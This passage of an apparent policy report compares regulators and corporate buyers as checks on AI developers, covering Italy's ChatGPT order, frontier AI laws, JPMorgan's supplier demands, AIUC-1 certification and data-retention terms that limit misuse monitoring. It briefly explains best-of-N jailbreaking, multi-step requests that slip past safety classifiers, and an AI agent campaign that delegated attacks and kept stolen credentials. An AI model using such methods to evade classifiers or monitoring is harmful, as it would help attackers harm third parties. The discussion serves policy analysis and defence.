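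OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, denied that the switch arose from the ban. She told Reuters that it came from a months-long effort to give users control of their data (Dastin and Tong, 2023, *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*). Murati had an obvious reason to deny the link, since she was also saying that OpenAI already complied with European privacy law.

But some of the evidence supports her. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to opt out of training since ChatGPT's launch by contacting support staff, and through an online form since February 2023. It also presented the switch as an easier alternative to its "existing opt-out process". When OpenAI reported on this condition on 28 April, it cited a form, and the Garante's summary of that report does not mention the switch. If OpenAI had built the switch mainly to satisfy the Garante, it would have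 been odd to leave it out of the report.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to offer the switch. It had adopted the no-training default for API customers four weeks before the order, and it announced its business subscription alongside the switch. Bennett thought the switch would appeal to organisations that had been wary of ChatGPT. Most likely, OpenAI was already planning something similar and the order made it more urgent. The months-long effort behind the feature does not by itself explain why OpenAI released it five days before a regulator's deadline.

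The law secured consumers a switch to opt out of training, which was less than the no-training default that paying API customers obtained the same spring. Thomas (2023) noted in *OpenAI Offers New Privacy Options for ChatGPT* that OpenAI would continue to train on consumers' conversations by default. The Garante had allowed this by letting OpenAI either ask for users' consent or rely on legitimate interest and give them an easy way to object, and OpenAI chose the second.

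Until late April 2024, OpenAI had no simple setting that let users refuse training without losing their chat history, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*.

### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It held that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had given people inadequate information, had not checked ages and had not run an earlier campaign as ordered in 2023. It also held that OpenAI should have reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the breach to Ireland's regulator within 72 hours, and said it had expected that regulator to pass the information on.

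OpenAI was setting up its European subsidiary in Ireland, and the existence of this subsidiary later determined the outcome of the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with a lead regulator in the country of that base. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and said it had referred continuing ones to the Irish authority.

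The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, rejected this argument on 18 March 2026 and annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. According to the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless another authority has already made a final decision. Having settled which regulator had authority over the case, the court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

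In *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) find the ruling unpersuasive. They doubt that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If it has none, no regulator could punish what happened when ChatGPT was launched. Under the court's reasoning, a developer under investigation in several countries could set up an EU subsidiary shortly before a decision and avoid every pending fine. They think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

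The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision by any European privacy regulator about ChatGPT's launch period. It argues that the temporary ban, rather than the fine, changed the product. The timing supports this, since OpenAI had made most of the changes 18 months before the fine. The commentary slightly overstates the Garante's influence by listing the training opt-out among the results, because ChatGPT's users, unlike non-users, already had one.

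Ireland's regulator has obtained similar results without fines. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train its Grok chatbot after the regulator took it to court. In each of these cases the developer responded to the prospect of having to stop, which a buyer also threatens when it refuses a product.

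### A regulator's order and a buyer's refusal

Regulators' orders and company bans differ most in whom they protect. The Italian order covered free users, children and people who had never opened ChatGPT, while Samsung's ban covered only Samsung. A buyer's demand can still help others if the developer changes its standard terms, as OpenAI did for API customers, but the developer decides how far the benefit extends. The law determines whom a regulator's order protects, although the Garante required some tools only for people in Italy. OpenAI chose to offer the objection form across Europe and the switch worldwide.

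The Garante also gave its reasons publicly. It published its conditions in Italian and English, so other developers could read what it expected and users could check whether OpenAI had complied. By contrast, the public learned Samsung's reasons because Bloomberg obtained a memo. However, the Garante withheld parts of its 2024 decision and temporarily removed the decision from its website after the court's ruling.

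A developer can challenge a regulator in court. OpenAI had 60 days to appeal against the April order, and it later got the fine overturned. It had no such right against Samsung, which did not have to justify its decision to anyone. The right to appeal protects developers from arbitrary treatment by the state, but it also makes legal enforcement more fragile than a buyer's refusal, which cannot be overturned for lack of authority.

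In this case the regulator got results faster than buyers did. OpenAI met seven conditions within a month of the Garante's order, whereas ChatGPT Enterprise appeared four months after Samsung's memo and would probably have appeared without it. This comparison makes the law look faster than it usually is, because the Garante was using an emergency power that already existed. Its ordinary procedure took 19 months to produce a fine, which then lasted 16 months. Writing a new law takes longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

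Refusing a regulator also costs a developer more than refusing a buyer. A developer that rejects a buyer's terms loses that sale, and possibly others. If OpenAI had rejected the Garante's terms, it would have stayed out of Italy and could have been fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. France and Spain had already begun to examine ChatGPT, so the dispute could have spread there too.

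### Duties for the most capable models

Privacy law let the Garante protect people who were not party to any contract, but only where personal data or children's use of the service was involved. It gave the authority no general power to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, harms that newer laws address directly.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to amend the Act. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes the changes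 as mainly affecting industrial AI systems and products that other EU laws already regulate.

Before California passed its law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would disclose more about their safety practices and testing, outside experts would check the claims, and the law would protect employees who raise concerns. The report also argued for a system to report harmful incidents, because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It did not endorse any particular bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, includes several of its ideas.

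SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers risks such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The potential victims need not be connected to the developer or its customers.

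New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law as a result of amendments. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Broadly the same group as in California |
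| Safety framework | A voluntary code of practice asks for one as a way to comply | Developer must publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Developer must publish and follow it |
| Risk assessment | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Developer must publish a summary with each new frontier model | Broadly as in California |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours |
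| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but leaves most of the content to them. It does not set a maximum level of risk for models or give the state power to approve releases. The EU's Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, but it makes less information public. Under the code of practice, developers send their full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this helps to manage the risks.

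The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is small for developers with revenue in the billions. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $7.6 million an hour, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more, partly because customers would hear of it.

### Whether buyers obtained any of this first

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, about two years before SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory. Governments did much to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the host governments that they would publish frameworks for severe risks.

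Private buyers played no documented part in these early steps. Their known demands in 2023 concerned data handling, reliability and copyright. None of them is on record as having obtained a published safety framework, a public assessment of catastrophic risk or a duty to report dangerous incidents to the authorities. Some may have received risk assessments privately, since companies rarely publish their contracts, but those would not have helped anyone else. Large customers had not made disclosure normal by June 2025, after nearly two years of enterprise sales. That month, Bommasani and colleagues still found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in what developers disclosed about their data, safety practices, testing before release and effects on society.

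Buyers have some advantages over legislatures. A bank can refuse a product without waiting for a law to pass, and can change its requirements when the product changes. Its security staff know which of its systems an AI agent could reach and how much harm a leak would do, and they can test the product before they approve it. A regulator often knows less about the technology and has to allow for what is feasible. For instance, the Garante let OpenAI erase false information that it could not correct, and told the company to choose its own method of checking ages. These advantages probably make purchasing decisions more effective than laws for confidentiality and product security, where the buyer would suffer the harm.

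A buyer's expertise and speed are much less useful when someone else would suffer the harm. Its expertise concerns its own systems, and its speed doesn't help outsiders if it has no reason to act for them. A developer can also persuade a buyer to give up a safety term in exchange for a discount, but it cannot make that deal with the state of California. And a law applies to competing developers at the same time. If one developer delays a model to test it for dangerous abilities, it may lose customers to a rival that does not, and those customers may never know that the rival skipped the tests. A law that requires both to test reduces that disadvantage, although thresholds for size and revenue exempt smaller developers from the strictest rules.

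Laws can also strengthen buyers. Banks that are required to check their suppliers have a reason to ask questions they might otherwise skip. Under SB 53, every customer, however small, can read a developer's framework before buying, and the state can penalise the developer for departing from it. Customers learn less about what goes wrong afterwards, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised summaries. A company choosing between two models therefore cannot look up which one has had more dangerous failures.

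## JPMorgan's letter to suppliers and the security review

Customers cannot look up a developer's dangerous failures, so most of what they know before buying comes from documents the developer provides during a security review. JPMorgan had limited the use of ChatGPT in 2023, and in April 2025 its security chief publicly told suppliers that yearly compliance checks were not enough. Suppliers had good reason to listen, because JPMorgan is the largest American bank and American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking, No. 5, Lori Beer, JPMorganChase* put its technology budget at $18 billion.

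### Opet's complaints about online software

Software as a service (SaaS), such as ChatGPT Enterprise, runs on the supplier's computers and reaches customers over the internet. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, JPMorgan's security chief, Patrick Opet (2025), complained that suppliers often sell their software only in this form. As a result, many companies depend on the same few providers, and an attack on one provider can quickly affect all its customers. Opet blamed much of the problem on competition, which pushes software companies to release features before making them secure.

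Opet's most technical complaint was about how these products connect to a company's own systems. Companies used to keep anything outsiders could reach, such as a website, separate from the internal systems that held their data. Many online products now connect directly to those systems through OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act inside another without the user's password. The application receives a token, a piece of code that gives it access. Opet's example was an AI service that organises calendars and has permission to read a company's email. An attacker who broke into that service could use its token to read confidential messages without breaking into the company itself.

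Apart from this example, Opet mentioned AI only briefly, warning that the rapid growth of AI and AI agents spreads the same risks to every organisation. He did not ask how developers train their models or what criminals might do with them. Buckley (2025) wrote in *Infrastructure for Trust* that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data, fairness assessments and monitoring of AI systems, but the letter contains no such requirement.

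Opet asked suppliers to rank security "equal to or above launching new products". He wanted them to ship products with secure default settings and give customers continuous evidence that the protections work. He named some existing remedies, including confidential computing, which shields data even while a program is processing it, and arrangements that let customers run the software on their own servers. He also urged other customers to reject risky integrations until suppliers offered something better. He set no deadline in the letter and did not threaten any supplier with the loss of a contract.

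Opet wrote that JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents in three years and that the bank had cut off some of them, but he didn't name any. Banking Dive cited two incidents from 2024. A flaw in a supplier's software let three employees see certain records of people in retirement plans, which the bank said affected more than 451,800 people. In July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted JPMorgan's trading. Neither incident was an attack or involved an AI product. They are good evidence that the bank depended on its suppliers, but weaker evidence of the risk from stolen tokens, which worried Opet most.

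### What suppliers changed

Lori Beer, JPMorgan's global chief information officer, told American Banker that suppliers' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that discussions were continuing. She did not name any product that a supplier had changed, and no supplier is on record as having changed one because of the letter.

The closest thing to a result of the letter is the SaaS Security Capability Framework, a list of security controls that suppliers should build into their products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards, released it on 24 September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *New framework sets baseline for SaaS security controls*. Opet's letter did not prompt the framework, though it may have drawn attention to it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SaaS Technical Controls Development* (2025) invited comments on a final draft on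 19 February, and the comment period closed on 3 April, about three weeks before the letter. MSSP Alert nevertheless presented the framework as an attempt to address the issues Opet had raised. MongoDB (2025), a database company that helped to write the framework, explained that SaaS products all offered different settings and levels of visibility, which created extra work and risk for customers.

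Suppliers also have a financial reason to resist some of what Opet wanted. Two consultants at the security firm Reversec told Computer Weekly's *Current SaaS delivery model a risk management nightmare, says CISO* that suppliers often reserve single sign-on and detailed activity logs for expensive plans. Amir Khayat, whose company Vorlon sells security for SaaS products, reported in SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* that nearly half of the 70 popular products Vorlon examined made customers buy an extra licence or contact support to see their security logs. A supplier that made these features standard would lose the income from selling them separately.

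JPMorgan also sets minimum controls that its suppliers must have in place, which is a stronger tool than an open letter. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists the changes the bank made that December, eight months after the letter. Suppliers must now keep a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in each program, so they can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. They must also encrypt every storage device that holds JPMorgan's data and regularly stage attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses.

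The list of changes does not mention AI, and it keeps many yearly reviews even though Opet had criticised suppliers for relying on annual checks. JPMorgan also relaxed its wording on suppliers' data policies, which previously had to cover "validation that it is not used beyond agreed terms". The bank deleted those words and left only a reference to use under the contract. For an AI supplier, that validation might have meant showing that JPMorgan's data had not been used for training.

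These requirements can still help other customers. JPMorganChase's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) requires suppliers to include the controls in their standard policies and procedures. A supplier that starts encrypting all its storage to satisfy JPMorgan will probably also encrypt the data of a small credit union that never asked for it. The benefits are in confidentiality and product security. There is no public count of how many suppliers changed anything.

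### A security review, step by step

Suppose a bank's programmers want to use an AI agent that writes code. The bank's security staff start by sending the supplier a questionnaire. They could use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which has 320 questions (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The supplier can answer all of them itself, so the completed questionnaire records what the supplier claimed but does not prove that any of the answers are true. That record may help the bank in a later dispute.

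The bank then asks for reports from outside auditors, usually beginning with SOC 2. A Type I report assesses the design of the supplier's controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and describes any failures the auditor found. These reports are useful evidence, but the supplier pays the auditor and decides which products they cover. An auditor may also confirm that a company manages its staff's passwords well without testing whether its coding agent obeys malicious instructions on a web page.

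ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for managing information security and AI, respectively. To certify a supplier, an outside body checks that the supplier has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and reviews its own work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, and shows that the supplier has a working process for the activities listed in the certificate. Bregkou describes ISO 42001 as setting requirements and "high-level control objectives" for governing AI. The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so the developers of a harmless translation tool and of a model that can break into company networks could both be certified.

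Suppliers often collect several of these documents. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) recorded that Cursor, an AI coding tool, listed only a SOC 2 Type II report until August 2026, when it added ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents. Cursor probably added them at least partly to satisfy corporate buyers, but the change to its website does not show which buyers had asked for them or whether the company altered the product to qualify.

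The supplier may also share the results of a penetration test, in which specialists it has hired try to break into its systems. The bank learns which weaknesses they found and, if they tested again, whether the supplier fixed them, but other weaknesses may remain. Mark Townsend of the technology company AcceleTrex told Computer Weekly that many suppliers provide one test report a year, while their products change constantly. For a coding agent, the bank should also check that the testers tried prompt injection, since a conventional test may cover only the website and servers.

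Meanwhile, the bank's lawyers negotiate a data-processing agreement, which the GDPR requires when a supplier handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The agreement limits what the supplier may do with the data and gives the bank a legal claim if the supplier breaks its terms. It does not prove that the supplier complies, and a bank with a written no-training promise usually cannot inspect the training data to confirm that its code is absent.

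The supplier also provides a list of subcontractors that will handle the bank's data. For a coding agent, these may include a cloud company and the developer of the underlying model, which has its own rules on how long it stores prompts. The bank can see from the list where its data may go, but not how well each subcontractor protects it. Opet complained that such dependencies were often opaque and extended the same risks further up the supply chain.

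The bank can then approve the product with limits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created AIUC-1, described how this might work in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC recommended that a bank record exactly which system it tested, what the system is allowed to do, which risks remain and who accepted them. In one of its examples, an agent might pay an unauthorised refund, so the bank allows it to use only approved payment tools, caps the value of its transactions and records every action. An independent tester then tries to make the agent break those limits.

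These limits can reduce the bank's risk even if the developer changes nothing. That weakens the pressure on the developer, because a bank that can contain an unreliable agent has less reason to insist on a better one. The bank's precautions also do nothing for the developer's other customers.

The bank gets another chance to refuse an AI product when the contract comes up for renewal, but the product can change many times before then. AIUC therefore recommended a new check whenever the supplier changes the model or its safety settings, or gives the agent new tools or permissions. The bank needs to recheck only what the change affects. This works only if the supplier tells customers about its changes, which the bank can require in the contract. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also advises customers not to rely solely on suppliers' audits, since a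 customer can configure a secure product badly.

### Counting what AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 shows more precisely which harms a certificate for AI products covers. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces all 49 requirements of the January 2026 version. The table sorts them by the main harm each addresses. Reliability here means the product gives correct answers and does only the job the customer bought it for.

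| Main purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 8 | Keep each customer's data from other customers; tell customers how training uses their data |
| Product security | 12 | Detect prompt injection; control who can use the system |
| Reliability | 7 | Prevent false answers; stop the agent from taking actions outside its job |
| Wider safety | 7 | Prevent harmful answers; block help with cyberattacks |
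| General management or several purposes | 15 | Keep logs; make a named person responsible for each change |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the table lists a rule against unauthorised actions by agents under product security, although the rule also makes agents more reliable. Confidentiality and product security together have 20 requirements and wider safety has seven, so moving a few would not change the overall pattern.

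Four of those seven requirements mainly protect people who use the product, such as a bank's customers when they talk to its chatbot. The supplier must prevent harmful answers, have outsiders test for them, plan how to respond if they cause serious harm, and tell users they are dealing with an AI. A bank already has a commercial reason to want all of this, because angry customers may leave. A fifth protects copyright and trademark owners. Only two address the danger of someone using the product to attack strangers, one covering cyberattacks and the other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

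AIUC-1 is also less strict about checking the risks of cyberattacks and weapons. The supplier must have safeguards for both and document them, but neither requirement calls for an outside test. In contrast, outsiders must test at least every three months whether the product invents facts, misuses its tools, strays from its purpose or gives harmful answers (the standard's examples include offensive content and risky advice). A supplier can add other dangers to its list of high-risk outputs, which outsiders must then test, but a company selling a refund agent would have little commercial reason to add biological weapons.

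Many companies that sell AI agents use another developer's model. AIUC-1 requires them to investigate that developer's data handling, treatment of personal information, security and legal compliance. The standard does not require them to find out how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, although checking legal compliance might lead them to the safety frameworks that California now requires. An agent company can therefore pass a bank's questions on to the model developer, and those questions can still be mostly about data.

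AIUC-1 supplements the older certificates. Bregkou compared a later version, from the second quarter of 2026, with the Cloud Security Alliance's list of 247 controls. Of these, 97 were deliberately left to SOC 2 and ISO 27001, such as the physical security of buildings. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends the certificate to companies that want to show potential enterprise customers that their AI is secure. That gives suppliers a reason to meet all 49 requirements, including the few that customers would not have asked for.

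### Laws that oblige banks to ask

Banks ask these questions partly because regulators expect them to check their suppliers. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. Under it, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier. The bank should investigate the supplier before signing, write protections into the contract and keep monitoring afterwards. The guidance is not legally binding, but the same regulators inspect banks and can criticise one that manages its suppliers carelessly.

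The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to specify where the supplier will process data, how it will protect the data and when the bank may end the contract. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier. European supervisors can directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector.

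These rules strengthen a bank's position in negotiations. A bank in the EU cannot legally give up its audit rights for an important function, and its competitors must ask for the same rights. A developer that refuses therefore risks losing a whole industry rather than one customer. Smaller banks gain most, because few developers would rewrite a contract for them alone.

The law may also have influenced Opet's letter, so the pressure on suppliers may have come partly from JPMorgan's regulators. DORA took effect three months before he wrote the letter, and American Banker noted that bank regulators were increasingly worried about dependence on a few cloud companies, one of his main complaints. But Opet did not mention DORA, and JPMorgan's own experience with suppliers would have given him enough reason to write.

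A later letter from JPMorgan shows more clearly how a law can affect developers through a buyer. On 24 February 2026, the bank wrote to suppliers of AI systems about new AI laws in several markets. In *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, Fox (2026) told them to design their systems so that people would not mistake an AI for a human. The systems should also be able to label or watermark AI-generated content, keep records and allow human oversight. Fox explained that JPMorgan relied on these features to meet its own legal obligations.

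Some of these demands protect people outside the contract, such as members of the public who might mistake a synthetic voice for a real person. Opet's letter contained no such demands. As with the copyright indemnities of 2023, the law had made buyers responsible for harm to others. Fox's letter is barely a page long and sets no deadline, and there is no public evidence of how suppliers responded. Developers that already had to follow the same laws may have made the changes without hearing from JPMorgan.

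Most rules on suppliers have the narrower aim of keeping banks running and protecting their customers' data and money, which benefits millions of people who aren't party to the contracts.

### What it would take to audit a developer's safety practices

A bank that wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon would learn little from the usual documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much deeper check on companies that develop the most capable models. Independent auditors would use unpublished information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Two of the co-authors work for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in certification.

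The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine the whole company as well as the products it sells. This matters because a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a customer's security review would not cover a model the customer is not buying.

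Auditors would need access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and documents about its decisions, and they would also interview staff. If a developer said it had thoroughly tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, a bank that sent a questionnaire would probably receive only the same claim. An auditor could read the full results, repeat some of the tests, and ask the testers whether managers had pressed them to approve the release early.

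Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The researchers consider this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier models. The second level requires more access and a broader look at the company, and the researchers want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet, partly because the necessary technology does not exist.

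Existing practice was far from this goal in December 2025. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, and developers often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again. Participation was voluntary, so evaluators depended on developers' goodwill. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest level. They also cite testing by the British and American governments that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. This testing affected safety more directly than any recorded result of a private security review.

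No developer could safely give thousands of customers this kind of access, because its trade secrets would leak. An independent auditor could examine the secrets once and publish a summary for everyone. This would also save customers the expense of hiring their own specialists in biological weapons or deceptive models, which a regional bank cannot afford. According to AIUC's submission, the Financial Stability Board already discusses pooled audits, in which several financial institutions share one examination of a supplier.

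Brundage and colleagues do expect customers to provide some of the demand. They argue that a good audit would help a developer win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Manufacturers choose to pay for its certification when people avoid products without it. The comparison works best when the purchaser is the one at risk, as when a faulty toaster could start a fire in the buyer's own kitchen.

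Their recommendations for speeding up adoption rely on governments instead. They want public agencies to require audits when they buy AI, and national governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. None of their eight main recommendations is addressed to private customers. They also warn that if only some developers agree to audits, the careful ones will bear costs that their rivals avoid.

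Private buyers could still help pay for such audits, because two of the four kinds of risk, information security and unintended behaviour, affect them directly. If auditors also examined misuse, a bank seeking assurance about its data would also be paying for a check that protects people outside the bank. AIUC-1 already combines these subjects in one certificate, though it does not require outsiders to test the safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

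## Zero data retention and the monitoring of misuse

A developer that promises never to train on a bank's prompts may still store them to look for misuse. OpenAI's *API data usage policies* (2023) introduced a no-training default for API customers, but the company still kept their data for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, or longer if the law required it. Storing the data creates a risk for the bank, because someone might leak it or demand it in court, but the stored record may also be the developer's only way to notice that a criminal is using the model to attack someone.

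### What a developer can see without stored prompts

A developer that stores text can review what an account has done, connect it with other accounts and decide whether to close them. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some involved in scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI used automated tools and human reviewers. The figure does not show how many of these cases depended on stored business data.

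Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, but some checks can still run while the model is working. Durner's *OpenAI Launch* quotes early terms in which OpenAI offered ZDR on request but could still run the customer's text through safety classifiers, which are programs that rate text for signs of misuse. A classifier can recognise a request for malware and block the answer without storing either.

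Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even when it discards the text, which helps against some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But Anthropic would have a record of about 297 blocked requests from one account, which is suspicious even without the text.

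An attack made of harmless-looking steps is harder to catch, because the classifier may not flag any of them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a separate conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many security professionals ask such questions for good reasons, so the developer needs to see the questions together and often needs more context.

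*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

### Current terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

All three developers offer some form of ZDR, with different conditions. The table gives their terms as of late 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's guide to its API data controls, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

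| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual storage | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to protect OpenAI's services or other people | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and misuse | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days |
| Who qualifies for ZDR | Customers that OpenAI approves | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Customers with a negotiated master agreement avoid the 90-day logs by default, but must also avoid features that store data |
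| Examples of excluded features | Files, batches, fine-tuning, saved conversations | Files, batches, code execution, most hosted agents | Answers based on Google Search (3 days) or Google Maps (30 days) |
| After a suspected violation | May withdraw ZDR from a customer for certain models, with written notice, then keep and read flagged content | May keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to 2 years | Staff may read flagged prompts of customers on the online terms, and Google may suspend access |
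| Most capable models | ZDR available, with an option for monitoring across requests | Fable and Mythos require 30-day storage unless the customer has a special arrangement | 30-day logs for one Gemini 4 version and for designated Anthropic and OpenAI models |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. It also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which excludes most customer content from the abuse logs but lets customers use features that store data.

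Anthropic's documents differ on how long it usually keeps customer data. *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises that the company will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but the newer page in the table says conversation content is not retained by default. A careful customer would ask for its contract to specify which applies.

A ZDR agreement also does not cover everything a customer's programmers might do. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block excluded features, so a programmer may upload a file without noticing that the agreement does not cover it. Google's Interactions API stores conversations unless the programmer turns storage off. For some Gemini models, Google also keeps data derived from prompts on disk for up to 24 hours by default, to speed up later answers.

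Data retention depends on both which model a company buys and where it buys it. Google logs every prompt and response sent through its cloud to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, unless the model's developer approves an exemption. Among Google's own models, the special 30-day rule applies only to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), and those logs stay inside the customer's environment.

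These terms can change after a customer signs up. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI allowed longer storage only when the law required it, then added harm prevention as another reason in July 2026.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the customers who objected

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and required conversations to be stored for 30 days for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version offered only to approved partners. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic explained that its classifiers could detect state espionage or data extortion only by analyzing many requests together. Its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated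 system had flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which now had to allow storage or do without the new models. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

A reasonable demand for confidentiality can put outsiders at risk when credentials are stolen. Suppose a criminal steals a law firm's login and uses it to prepare an attack on a hospital. Because the firm insisted on ZDR to protect its clients, the developer discards each request after answering it and cannot connect the requests later. This leaves the hospital more exposed to the attack, even though the firm has done nothing wrong.

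Some customers refused the rule immediately. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the change. Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was selling the same model to its own business customers at the time. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, the worry was that investigating flagged content could expose Microsoft's data to a rival. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring could also let governments see the data.

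Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, also declined to use the model, which would have required letting Anthropic store the foundation's private test questions.

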